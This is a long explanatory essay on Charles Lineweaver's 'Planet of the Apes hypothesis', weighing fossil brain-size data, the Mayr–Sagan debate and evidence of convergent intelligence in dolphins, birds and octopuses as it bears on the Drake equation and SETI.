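# Lineweaver's "Planet of the Apes hypothesis": is human-like intelligence a convergent result of evolution?

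## What is the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, and why did Lineweaver reject it?

The Planet of the Apes hypothesis is the claim that evolution tends towards human-like intelligence because a niche for it exists. It implies that if humans had never appeared, or wiped themselves out, some other species would eventually fill that niche, and that the same should happen on other planets with life. Charles Lineweaver, an astronomer at the Australian National University, named the hypothesis but rejects it. The name can cause confusion about his position, and Mullen (2008), in *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes*, opened an interview with him by asking about "your" hypothesis. Lineweaver (2009), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that the fossil record and the tree of life both count against it.

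The dispute matters most to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which looks for signals from other civilizations, mostly with radio telescopes. If evolution tends to produce human-like intelligence, a planet with life will probably produce a species capable of sending such signals, given time. Otherwise, the galaxy could be full of life but have almost no signals to detect.

In the 1968 film Planet of the Apes, astronauts land on a planet where gorillas carry rifles, chimpanzees use cameras and humans cannot speak. The planet turns out to be Earth. Humans had destroyed their own civilization and lost their speech, and the apes had moved into the "intelligence niche" they left vacant. In ecology, a niche is a way of making a living that an environment offers. Lineweaver rejects the assumption behind the plot, that an intelligence niche exists and that natural selection pushes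 animals into it. Mullen records his more general version of the assumption, which is that smarter organisms are fitter in all kinds of environments, so creatures anywhere in the universe should be getting smarter.

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar features in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Birds and bats both fly, for example, but their last common ancestor had no wings. Contingency is the dependence of an evolutionary outcome on particular past events that need not have happened. Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* gives the example of the asteroid that finished off the dinosaurs, which might have hit other debris and missed the Earth. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, however many times the history of life were replayed. Another palaeontologist, Dale Russell, was more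 hopeful, and in the early 1980s he devised a "dinosauroid", an imaginary dinosaur with a human shape. The dispute is about whether human-like intelligence is convergent, like flight, or depended on one chain of events.

### The Drake equation and the radio telescope

Astronomers usually meet this question as one factor in a product. The radio astronomer Frank Drake helped to organize the 1961 conference that marked the birth of SETI. To give the debate some order, he split the number N of detectable civilizations in the galaxy into seven factors, as a *Guest Editorial* on a workshop held fifty years later recounts:

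N = R* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- n_e is the number of planets in each such system that are suitable for life.
- f_l is the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises.
- f_i is the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligent life evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which a civilization able to communicate across space develops.
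- L is the number of years for which such a civilization stays detectable.

The Planet of the Apes hypothesis amounts to the claim that f_i is large. A guess by Drake in the *Rare Earth Debate* (2002), an online exchange among astronomers, planetary scientists and palaeontologists, shows how much f_i matters. Assuming that Earth-like planets are common and that life on them usually has time to evolve an intelligent species, he estimated that the first six factors together give about one new civilization a year. If each stays detectable for 10,000 years, N, the expected number of detectable civilizations, is 10,000, and the nearest is about 1,000 light years away. N is proportional to f_i, so if f_i were ten thousand times smaller and the other factors stayed the same, N would be one.

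Lineweaver's evidence bears on the product of f_i and f_c, not on f_i alone. He defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build and operate radio telescopes, which requires both the step that f_i measures and the step that f_c measures. A planet of highly intelligent dolphins would not count. His definition cannot distinguish a case where f_i is 0.5 and f_c is 0.001 from one where f_i is 0.0005 and every intelligent species builds a transmitter, because the product is the same. Other work, such as Mussini's *Children of time* (2023), treats the two factors separately.

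Lineweaver merged them because he was using his opponents' definition of intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan had made building radio telescopes the standard for an intelligent alien, and the palaeontologist Peter Ward, in a debate reported in Astrobiology Magazine's *Our Lonely Galaxy* (2003), called this the radio astronomers' definition of intelligence. Only intelligence of this kind can be found by a radio search. The merger matters little for estimating N, which depends on their product anyway. It matters more for the question of whether *minds* are rare, which Lineweaver's conclusion does not answer.

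### Simpson, Mayr and Sagan

Lineweaver was joining an argument more than forty years old. In 1964 George Gaylord Simpson, a leading evolutionary biologist, published "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" in the journal *Science*, objecting to how confidently people extrapolated from life on Earth to humanoids elsewhere. David Darling's website quotes his central point: "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist." The chain is very long, and each step could have happened differently. Simpson called the search for other humanoids a gamble "at the most adverse odds with history".

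The zoologist Ernst Mayr made a similar case against Carl Sagan in a 1995 exchange, reprinted in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996). They agree that planets are plentiful and that life probably arises on many of them, but disagree about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Mayr argued that it is unlikely because so many lineages never evolved it. For 2 billion years life consisted only of simple cells without a nucleus, and none of their lineages led to intelligence. Animals later branched into 60 to 80 phyla, but only one, the chordates, produced high intelligence, and only in one of some 24 orders of mammals. Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one founded a civilization. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. Mayr could think of only two explanations for the difference: either selection does not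 favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

Sagan's answer is better than its critics sometimes admit. He granted that nobody should expect to find humans elsewhere, but SETI looks for the "functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creature that can build and operate a radio telescope, whatever its chemistry, shape or number of limbs, and whether it lives on land, in the sea or in the air. Such a creature need not have evolved the way humans did. There may be many evolutionary pathways to intelligence, each unlikely, but their combined probability may still be substantial.

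A little arithmetic, which Sagan did not give, brings out the force of this. Suppose that K independent routes lead from microbes to radio telescopes, and that life on a given planet has a probability p of completing any one of them. The probability that it completes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each route has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of producing human-like intelligence, the chance that at least one succeeds is one in a million with a single route and about 63% with a million routes. Simpson's long chain of accidents shows that p is tiny for the human route, but it gives no estimate of K, the number of routes. So the improbability of one route doesn't make this kind of outcome improbable unless there are few routes. Sagan's argument has a problem because he had no estimate of K either.

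He did argue that technical intelligence becomes likely given enough time. Other things being equal, he wrote, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. He imagined a curve for the chance that a planet has produced technical intelligence, which starts very low, reaches something like 50% after 5 billion years and approaches 100% after 10 billion. Since some Sun-like stars are 10 billion years old, many civilizations should be older than ours. Mayr dismissed this as "strictly deterministic thinking", which is not quite fair, because the curve shows probabilities. But its only data point is the Earth, where a technical civilization took about 4.6 billion years to appear.

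Sagan's sharpest reply concerned the counting itself. Mayr took each species as a trial and found one success in 50 billion. Take each planet as a trial, Sagan said, and the record is one success out of one, with another 5 billion years of evolution still to run. If a single planet is too small a sample for that second inference, it is too small for Mayr's as well: "he cannot have it both ways". I find no good answer to this in Mayr's closing remarks,

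 where he observes only that nobody has evidence of other planets stocked with species.

They also disagreed about f_c. Mayr counted at least 20 human civilizations, only one of which learned to send signals into space. Sagan replied that the others didn't have enough time, and that the Aztecs might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilization. He added that to survive for long, any civilization must learn to track asteroids, and so must master radar and radio. Mayr asked how the survivors of an impact could acquire electronics through selection.

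Drake went further than Sagan in the 2002 debate, making a claim that could be checked against evidence. He said the fossil record is "quite clear" that brains have grown steadily more capable in all varieties of animals, and that mass extinctions may even have sped this up by sparing the cleverer creatures. Given enough time, he argued, a planet should produce several intelligent species. He thought that humans being alone so far proves nothing, because these species do not arise at the same time and the first will find itself alone.

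### Why Dollo's law does not settle the matter

Dollo's law might seem a quicker way to refute Sagan. The Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed in 1893 that an organism never returns exactly to a former state, which implies that a lost species does not evolve again. The modern explanation is that when a lineage stops using a feature, mutations gradually damage the genes that build it, and further mutations are extremely unlikely to restore them all.

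But the law rules out only exact repetition, which Sagan's argument never required. According to National Geographic's *Recoil from Dollo's Law*, whales did not regain the fins of their fish ancestors. They evolved paddles instead, which are functionally equivalent to fins. Dollo's law can therefore hold without exception while new structures repeatedly evolve to do the same job.

Lineweaver treats building radio telescopes as a peculiarity of one species. He told Mullen that nobody expects to find Indian elephants orbiting Alpha Centauri, so nobody should expect to find anything else that is specific to one species. This argument works only if building telescopes is more like being an Indian elephant than like having a paddle. That is the point in dispute, so the analogy needs supporting evidence.

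### Lineweaver's evidence and the shape of his paper

His most direct evidence comes from continental drift. New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America each spent tens of millions of years cut off from the lineages that led to humans, and Lineweaver treats them as separate tests of the hypothesis. The growth in brain size that separates humans from the other great apes took 2 to 3 million years. The isolated lands had 10 to 30 times as long, and none produced anything more human-like than what it started with. io9's *Failure of the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis* (2008), a report of one of his talks, points out that the hypothesis implies Madagascar should have high-level primates instead of lemurs, and New Zealand should have super-intelligent giant birds.

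This is a reasonable test of Sagan's idea of many pathways, since a large K ought to leave some trace on Earth. But the comparison of times makes Lineweaver's case look stronger than it is. The two to three million years cover only the last stage of the evolution of human-like intelligence, which began with an ape that already had hands and a large brain. A lemur or a flightless bird would have to evolve much more.

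His students sometimes object, much as Drake did, that every lineage is evolving toward human-like intelligence and humans merely got there first. Lineweaver answers that a trend should be visible before it reaches its end. He expects zoologists to say that the smartest animal in New Zealand or Australia is no closer to building a radio telescope than its ancestors were 50 million years ago. This answers Drake's claim of a steady advance, but it doesn't rule out a planet where little changes for a very long time and then one lineage evolves human-like intelligence quickly.

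Lineweaver posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2007. He lectured on it at his university on 12 March 2008 and gave the interview to Mullen that July. Springer published it in 2009 as a chapter of the book *From Fossils to Astrobiology*. He supported SETI throughout. The university's notice of the lecture, *E.T. not likely to have human-like intelligence* (2008), quotes his reasons: he may be wrong about the evidence, the search is cheap for science, and new instruments often make discoveries when pointed at unexplored territory. He also told Mullen that the search inspires people. His support for SETI is consistent with his doubts about human-like intelligence. Gould, who also doubted that there would be a second *Homo sapiens*, signed a petition for SETI that Sagan organized in 1982.

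Lineweaver begins with a plot of brain size against time that SETI's supporters cite as proof of a trend. He attributes its upward slope to two biases in how people build and read it. Some animals, such as dolphins, seem to have evolved intelligence independently, but he objects that they share most of their evolutionary history with humans, so their large brains are not independent cases. He adds that even a large brain is far from enough to produce technology, particularly in an animal that lives underwater and has no hands. Finally, he asks who occupied the supposed niche for human-like intelligence a billion years ago if it has always existed, and why anyone should believe in a general category of intelligent life that has only one known member.

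## Does the fossil record show animals becoming more intelligent?

Fossils do not preserve intelligence, but a skull preserves the size of the brain it held, so people looking for a trend have mostly looked for growing brains. Absolute size is a poor guide, because large bodies come with large brains whether or not their owners are clever. Harry Jerison, a psychologist who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and extinct animals, dealt with this by means of the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. His formula for mammals, which *Digital Cranial Endocast of Hyopsodus (Mammalia, “Condylarthra”)* applies to a small fossil species, takes both masses in grams:

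EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The power of 2/3 comes from geometry. A body's surface area grows as the 2/3 power of its volume, and Jerison thought of the brain as turning a three-dimensional body into a two-dimensional map.

Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, measured 172 brains and endocasts (casts of the inside of a skull). An animal's encephalization quotient (EQ) is its brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. A 70,000 g human has an expected brain mass of about 204 g and an actual brain mass of 1,370 g, which gives an EQ of 6.7. A 3,000 g cat has an expected brain mass of about 25 g, and the measured mass was close to that, which gives an EQ of 1.02.

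EQ is different from the brain's share of body mass. In the LessWrong discussion *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life*, one commenter proposed that ants beat humans, since an ant is 6% brain (a human is about 2%). Another calculated an EQ of about 0.08 for a 4-milligram ant, but acknowledged that the formula was meant only for mammals.

Even among mammals, a higher EQ does not always mean a cleverer animal. In measurements by Jerison and colleagues, a saki (a small South American monkey) scores 2.52, higher than the 2.28 of a chimpanzee, whose brain is nine times heavier. For fossils, body mass also has to be estimated, and the EQ depends on the formula used. The rat-sized *Hyopsodus* has an EQ of 0.36 by Jerison's formula and 0.49 by another.

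### Jerison's plot and the elephant's nose

Lineweaver thinks Drake's belief that the fossil record shows brains steadily improving comes mainly from Jerison's work. The best evidence in that work is a plot of relative brain size in vertebrate groups over the past 200 million years, with the average living mammal set at 1. Every group starts near the bottom, and the line leading to humans climbs past the insect-eaters, lemurs, monkeys and apes to finish at the top with the dolphins.

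Lineweaver objects that anyone could draw such a line for the most extreme feature of any species. To show this, he invented a "nasalization quotient", the length of an animal's nose divided by the length of its body. Elephants have the highest value today, so their ancestors must have had lower ones. A plot of that lineage over time would rise steadily, but nobody concludes from this that life tends towards long noses. Humans also have unusually small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that handle smell, and by the same reasoning their shrinkage would be a general law of evolution.

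For any trait, a lineage that began at an ordinary value and ended at a record one must have risen in between, whether selection favoured the trait in all lineages, only in that one, or in none. The human line on the plot is therefore not evidence of a general trend among animals.

Mullen made a fair objection to the comparison. The elephant's ancestors may have needed a long nose for one way of life, perhaps to breathe while swimming, whereas intelligence is supposed to help in every environment. Lineweaver replied that if intelligence helped everywhere, EQ should rise over time in all organisms, and that the data do not show this.

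Lineweaver also objects that the plot's lines represent very different numbers of species. The human and dolphin lines each represent one species, while the line for archaic mammals represents thousands and the one for lower vertebrates tens of thousands. He calls this gerrymandering, and predicts that if every species had its own line, some would rise, some would fall and the vast majority would stay level.

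His own redrawing of the plot is less convincing. He removes the three lines that rose after they split from the human lineage (birds, dolphins, and hoofed mammals and carnivores together) and observes that all the remaining increase lies on the human line, but removing the others made that result almost inevitable. He also discounts those three lines because they share a long ancestry with humans, but the redrawn plot doesn't strengthen that argument. The prediction about species is more useful because biologists can test it, and two teams have since tested something close to it.

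### Two tests on mammals

Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, collected brain and body sizes for 511 fossil and living mammal species from six orders (large groups such as primates and carnivores). They estimated when each species' genus first appeared, then tested whether species from more recent genera have larger brains for their body size. Where they had a usable family tree, they also accounted for how closely the species were related.

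Brain size rose clearly across the 511 species as a whole, but not in every order. Brains grew in primates, carnivores, whales and dolphins, and the group that contains horses and rhinos. Insect-eaters and even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and cattle, showed no significant change. Trends also differed within orders. Among carnivores, brains grew in the dog-like branch but not in the cat-like branch. Monkeys and apes had the steepest slope, 16 times that of the cat-like carnivores.

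Shultz and Dunbar attribute the differences to social life. Across the six orders, the slope correlates at 0.92 with the share of living species that form stable groups. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* points out that nearly all living cats are solitary, and cats are the carnivores whose brains barely grew. But six orders are a small sample for a correlation, and only four of the insect-eaters were fossils, so the evidence that they didn't change is weak.

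Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, used data from 1,504 species to question the relation between brain and body size on which EQ is based. Jerison's formula treats this relation as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Venditti and colleagues found that a curve fits much better, because brain size increases more slowly with body size in large animals. In the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44% less per unit of body mass than in the smallest. A formula with a fixed power therefore underestimates how big large animals' brains are relative to their bodies.

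To test for a trend, they estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along every branch of the species' family tree, then added up the change along the path from the root to each species. Across mammals as a whole, the species with the most total change have larger brains than the others, which would not be the case if brains had shrunk as readily as they grew.

When Venditti and colleagues let the trend differ between orders, they found it only in primates (slope 2.07), carnivores (1.85) and rodents (1.00). All other mammals together showed no significant trend, so these three orders account for the overall rise, which on its own could be cited in support of Drake. Rodents are the doubtful case, because their slope is about half that of primates and because only primates and carnivores stood out when the team compared how often brains and bodies had grown along the branches. In primates,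 the brain grew on more than 80% of branches and the body on fewer than 65%.

Only the first study found a rising trend in whales and dolphins. Both found no general tendency for mammals to evolve larger brains for their size, which supports Lineweaver. His prediction that the vast majority of species would stay level has less support. Primates, carnivores and rodents make up more than half of the species in the later study (773 of 1,504). A rising trend in an order does not mean that every species in it has a larger brain for its size than its ancestors had, but these three orders are too large to count as a few exceptions.

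Mammals may also show a general trend in how much of the brain's surface is neocortex, the layered outer sheet that only mammals have. In measurements by Jerison and colleagues, the average share rose from 15–20% about 60 million years ago to 50–58% today, depending on which of their summary figures is used. They averaged over an uneven collection of specimens without correcting for how closely the species were related, and Jerison's co-authors warn that more modern methods may change the result. Until somebody applies those methods, it would be rash to conclude from EQ alone that most mammalian brains did not change.

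### The largest brain can grow when the average does not

SETI needs only one species per planet that can build a radio telescope, so the average animal does not have to get smarter. The largest brain size among a planet's species can keep increasing while the average stays the same.

Dale Russell, the palaeontologist who devised the dinosauroid, compiled the highest relative brain sizes known from successive periods of the Earth's history. He titled a 1983 paper on extraterrestrial life *Exponential Evolution*. The economist Robin Hanson cited that paper, along with Jerison, when he wrote in *Re: Fermi's Paradox, again* that relative brain size has risen "somewhat steadily" in mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out.

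Russell himself was not optimistic about intelligence elsewhere. In earlier work he had found that the maximum rose more slowly after about 230 million years ago. He calculated that at this slower rate, evolving from the first simple animals to a human level would take 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

The rise in the highest EQ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the longest nose length has risen too. *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (Bogonovich, 2011) set out a way to test whether the rise in EQ requires any selection for intelligence. Suppose that each lineage's EQ changes at random, with rises and falls equally likely, but cannot drop below some floor. If the first lineages start near the floor, they can only spread upwards as they multiply, so the highest EQ rises while most species stay near the bottom. The average also rises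 slightly.

Some mathematics shows how well this can imitate a trend. Suppose that the number of lineages grows at a constant rate r, and that the random changes add σ² to the variance of log EQ in each unit of time. A standard result for branching random walks is that the maximum of log EQ then rises, in the long run, by about

σ√(2r)

per unit of time. This is a constant, so the record EQ itself grows exponentially. An exponential rise in the record therefore cannot distinguish a universal pressure towards larger brains from no pressure at all.

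Random change may not raise the highest EQ to the human level. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that large brains use a lot of energy and make human births difficult, so selection will stop brain size from drifting far above the average unless larger brains bring some benefit.

The history of primates supports this. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size in primates increased directionally for more than 55 million years, and that it changed 23 times faster than the mammalian background rate on the branch leading to humans. Random drift describes this trend poorly. Something favoured larger brains in primates in particular, and the candidates include social life, diet, and visually guided grasping. Nobody knows how often such a combination would arise on another planet.

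So Lineweaver is right that neither the human line nor the rising record is evidence of a general pressure towards intelligence, and without such a pressure the Planet of the Apes hypothesis has no mechanism. But his argument does not establish that human-like intelligence is improbable. On a planet with enough lineages and enough time, a local burst of selection might produce it in one lineage even if the average brain hardly changed.

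### Isolated continents

The isolated lands are a more direct test. Lineweaver compares their long isolation with the last 2 to 3 million years of human brain growth, but that growth began in primates that had already been evolving for at least 55 million years. Animals on lands isolated for 50 to 100 million years therefore had about as much time as the primates did, or at most twice as much.

Lineweaver counts about half a dozen such experiments. If each had a 30% chance of producing human-like intelligence, all six would fail about 12% of the time (0.7^6). The failures are therefore good evidence against the view that human-like intelligence was nearly certain to evolve, which is roughly what his opponents in the lecture hall believed, but much weaker evidence against a moderate chance.

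South America has the best fossil record of brain size among these lands. Jerison and colleagues measured several notoungulates, which were extinct South American hoofed mammals. Two that lived 25 million years ago had EQs of 0.51 and 0.86. Four from about 16 to 17 million years ago had EQs between 0.31 and 0.38, and one from 6 million years ago had an EQ of 0.29. By contrast, EQ rose in northern horses, from 0.41 about 53 million years ago to 0.77 at 32 million years ago and 1.07 at 10 million years ago.

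One notoungulate, *Typotheriopsis*, breaks the pattern with an EQ of 1.74 about 8 million years ago. That figure assumes a body mass of less than 7 kg, yet a close relative with a smaller brain is listed at 80 kg. Jerison died while the paper was in review, and his co-authors could not trace the sources of all the body masses, so an error seems likely. The neocortex figures are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on body mass. Neocortex covered 26 to 33% of the brain's surface in the older notoungulates and about 49% in the two most recent. Those two are close relatives, so the difference may be limited to their family. Still, the brains of South American mammals may have changed in ways that EQ does not measure.

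An arms race between predators and prey would explain why brains grew faster in the north. As hunters get better at catching prey, selection favours prey that are better at escaping, which in turn favours better hunters. South America's native hunters seem to have put less pressure on their prey. *Borhyaena*, a marsupial-like predator that lived there 17 million years ago, had an EQ of 0.42, while six northern carnivores from 15 to 10 million years ago ranged from 0.62 to 1.23. Russell reported a related suggestion, that isolated animals had too little exchange with large, varied regions.

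If either explanation is right, isolation itself limited brain size, and small or isolated lands are poor models of a whole planet. But either explanation would also partly support Lineweaver's view, since a trend that depends on particular rivals or a large continent is not universal. When Mullen suggested that intelligence might need certain environmental conditions, Lineweaver agreed that one could argue this, but said it is hard to tell what caused what in biology and recalled that Gould called such explanations "Just So" stories.

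South America was also less isolated than Lineweaver claimed. Mullen reports him as saying that it was independent of the human lineage for about 100 million years, but monkeys reached it from Africa more than 30 million years ago. The saki with the EQ of 2.52 is one of their descendants.

Lineweaver's students object that every lineage is evolving toward human-like intelligence and humans merely got there first. He replies that other lineages should then be visibly closer to it than their ancestors were. This is a reasonable test, because primates would have passed it: their brains grew for tens of millions of years before any of them developed technology. The South American herbivores fail the test on EQ. Northern carnivores pass it on brain size, although it is far from clear that larger brains brought dogs, for example, any closer to being able to build a radio telescope.

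In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter suggested that the first species to evolve human-like intelligence prevents others from evolving it. Humans have spread over the whole planet and have enslaved or hunted elephants. Lineweaver allows for something similar with heads, which evolved only once, perhaps because the first animals with heads prevented later ones from evolving. But humans could not have held back other species before humans existed, and the isolated lands had tens of millions of years before then for it to evolve.

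## Do dolphins, crows and octopuses show that intelligence evolves repeatedly?

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at the University of Cambridge, thinks evolution was bound to produce something like a human. His argument rests on how often distantly related lineages have evolved the same feature, and does not require brains to grow in most lineages. He explains this repetition by arguing that few designs work, so lineages facing the same problem tend to end up with the same one. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, writes of a landscape that leaves "surprisingly few choices".

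Conway Morris's standard example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina. Vertebrates and octopuses both have one, though in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022) he says their last common ancestor had a simple eye-spot at most. Some jellyfish and even some single-celled organisms evolved similar eyes. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, and he thinks it evolved at least twice within the dinosaur group that includes birds. Sabre teeth evolved in both cats and thylacosmilids, which were extinct marsupial-like predators. Both groups are mammals and inherited canine teeth, so lengthening them may have been a small step. Conway Morris replies that fish and even beetles have evolved similar fangs.

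Conway Morris extends the argument to behaviour and minds. In *The non-prevalence of humanoids* (2003), he counts the farming and warfare of ants as convergent. His best examples of convergent cognition are apes and crows. Ravens plan ahead, and crows count and use tools. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), thinks a bird with a 10-gram brain does about as well as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Conway Morris told the University of Cambridge that "intelligence is convergent" and that something analogous to a human is therefore very likely to evolve.

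Only some ingredients of human-like intelligence have evolved repeatedly, so it is an extrapolation to conclude that the whole was inevitable. Camera eyes and sabre teeth, by contrast, evolved several times as finished products. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) objects that human intelligence evolved once, like feathers or the elephant's trunk. Conway Morris himself believes in a deep gulf between humans and other animals. He cites experiments in which crows learned to drop stones into tubes of water to bring floating food within reach. When the experimenters hid a connection between two of the tubes under the floor, the crows could learn which set-up worked only by laborious trial and error, whereas a child quickly sees it.

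### Did the lineages evolve independently?

Lineweaver accepts that eyes and large brains appeared in several lineages, but denies that they evolved independently. He argues that two lineages cannot converge by more than they first diverged. Life is about 4,000 million years old, and the animals that evolved eyes have been separate for roughly 500 million years, or about 12% of that time. For the other 88% they were the same organisms, and were already evolving the biochemistry of light detection. Humans and dolphins separated about 85 million years ago, so by the same method they have been separate for only 2% of their history.

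That long common history, he argues, gave their descendants the same genetic "toggle switches", controls that can change a body part without a new design. The common ancestor of humans and dolphins already had a head, a small brain and the genes that regulate its growth. The dolphins' side of the split led to about two thousand species. With changes to the same few hundred or few thousand switches occurring across so many species, some were likely to end up with large brains. Extraterrestrials would not have inherited these switches, so Lineweaver thinks we can't use the pattern on Earth to predict how they would evolve.

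The percentages are a poor measure of dependence because they are based on years, and for most of those years there were no nerves. If life had stayed microbial for another 4,000 million years and everything afterwards had happened the same way, the figure for eyes would be 6% instead of 12%, even though the same eyes would have evolved from the same ancestor. Dependence is better judged by what the last common ancestor had when the lineages split and how much of it the later feature reuses.

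Biologists call such reuse deep homology: machinery inherited from a common ancestor underlies features that look independently evolved. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their lenses and retinas separately, but Lineweaver points out that eyes throughout the animal kingdom share the same basic photoreceptor proteins. The camera eye is therefore convergent as an organ and inherited in some of its parts. For life elsewhere, the distinction can be written as a product:

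P(intelligence, given life) = P(toolkit, given life) × P(intelligence, given toolkit)

Here the toolkit is whatever machinery all the large-brained lineages inherited. Convergence among them is evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve once that toolkit exists, but it leaves unknown how likely the toolkit itself is to evolve. This part of Lineweaver's argument does not depend on the percentages.

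Conway Morris does have some evidence about the first factor. Many components of nervous systems are older than animals. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that other animals use to receive signals at the junctions between nerve cells. The growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times as much acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in animal nerves, as a rat's brain. But these organisms all share a common ancestor, so they may have inherited the components from it. Components that evolved more than once are better evidence. Sodium channels, which nerve cells use to fire, evolved separately in animals, their single-celled relatives and bacteria. Insects detect smells with proteins that have the same seven-helix shape as the sensory receptors of other animals but a different origin. Common ancestry does not explain these similarities, so the toolkit looks less like a lucky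 accident, although nobody can calculate how likely it was to evolve.

### Heads and octopuses

Lineweaver also looks for convergence on a family tree of all life with about 60 branches. Heads occur only on the branch that includes humans, and he traces them all to a single species that lived 600 or 700 million years ago. Plants and fungi, the closest relatives of animals, show no tendency to evolve heads. Since human-like intelligence probably requires a head, he concludes that it may depend on a fluke.

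Most of the branches on this tree are microbes, and all animals sit on one twig, so wings would fail the same test even though they evolved at least four times. If the first heads suppressed later ones, which Lineweaver allows but thinks is difficult to establish, heads would have evolved only once, however easily they can evolve.

Mussini objects more directly that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably had no brain. If so, brains evolved at least twice, and the octopus's large brain is not an enlarged version of one that vertebrates also inherited. Both lineages did inherit nerve cells, so the toolkit argument still applies, but to a much simpler toolkit.

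Octopuses solve puzzles, and one species assembles shelters that it carries for later use. Cuttlefish can turn down food now to get better food later. Lineweaver uses octopuses as evidence for his view, since 600 million years of separate evolution has not brought them close to building a radio telescope. Mussini answers that the lineages split 600 million years ago, but octopus intelligence is much younger.

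He infers its age from several kinds of evidence. The nautilus, a relative that kept its shell, probably still has the ancestral type of brain, a ring of nerve tissue around the gullet with little internal structure. The ancestors of octopuses and squid reduced or lost their shells within the last 360 million years, which would have exposed them to predators and made it easier to live in complicated habitats on the sea floor. The last common ancestor of living octopuses dates only from the late Mesozoic, late in the age of dinosaurs, and probably did not live on the sea floor. The vampire squid, an early branch of the octopus lineage, has a smooth brain, so the folded brains of some coastal octopuses probably evolved later, and more than once.

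The table lists four lineages alongside Lineweaver's measure. The EQs and the first three split dates are his, and the percentages follow his method. The other entries come from Mussini.

| Lineage | Split from the human line (million years ago) | Share of life's history spent apart | Brain of the last common ancestor | When high intelligence probably evolved (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
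| Octopuses | 600 | 15% | Probably none | Within about the last 100 |
| Crows and parrots | 310 | 8% | EQ below 0.1 | Parrots 30–40, crows 15 or less |
| Dolphins | 85 | 2% | EQ about 0.2 | 15–20 |
| South American monkeys | More than 36 | 1% | Relative size like a tarsier's | Less than 27 |

Mussini counts at least eight lineages in which intelligence, social life and tool use came together: octopuses with their squid and cuttlefish relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. In all eight, this happened within roughly the last 100 million years, after more than 400 million years of animal life without any known case.

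Mussini explains the delay by random change, which can raise the record EQ without any selection and does so faster as the number of species grows. Lineweaver asks who filled the intelligence niche a billion years ago. On this account nobody did, because there had been too few lineages and too little time. But the explanation assumes that the number of species grew exponentially, which palaeontologists dispute. Mussini concedes that if diversity levelled off instead, the recent burst would need some special cause.

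The eight origins are also not equally independent. Three of the lineages are primates, which began with grasping hands and similar brains, so Lineweaver's objection applies fully to them. Two others, whales and elephants, also enlarged a mammalian brain. On a strict count there are three cases: mammals, birds and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives). Whether birds count as a separate case depends on how much of their brain they inherited from the ancestor they share with mammals.

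### How birds and mammals build their brains

Mammals reason with the neocortex, a sheet of six layers of neurons. Birds have nothing that looks like it. Much of their forebrain consists of clusters of cells, including the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in the DVR resemble those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later came to the opposite conclusion after finding that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryonic brain.

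Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) tracked when and where neurons form in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. The finished sensory circuits look much alike, but they form at different times, in a different order and from different regions. The team concluded that convergent evolution probably shaped these circuits.

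In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues catalogued the cell types of the chicken forebrain and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen signals, with mice and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, are similar in the hippocampal regions but have diverged elsewhere. Quanta Magazine reports that in the third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning to find stretches of DNA that chickens, mice and humans share and that influence the development of the neocortex or the DVR.

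These results favour Conway Morris and Mussini on the circuits and Lineweaver on the components. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits both views, because birds and bats evolved wings separately but from the same inherited forelimb.

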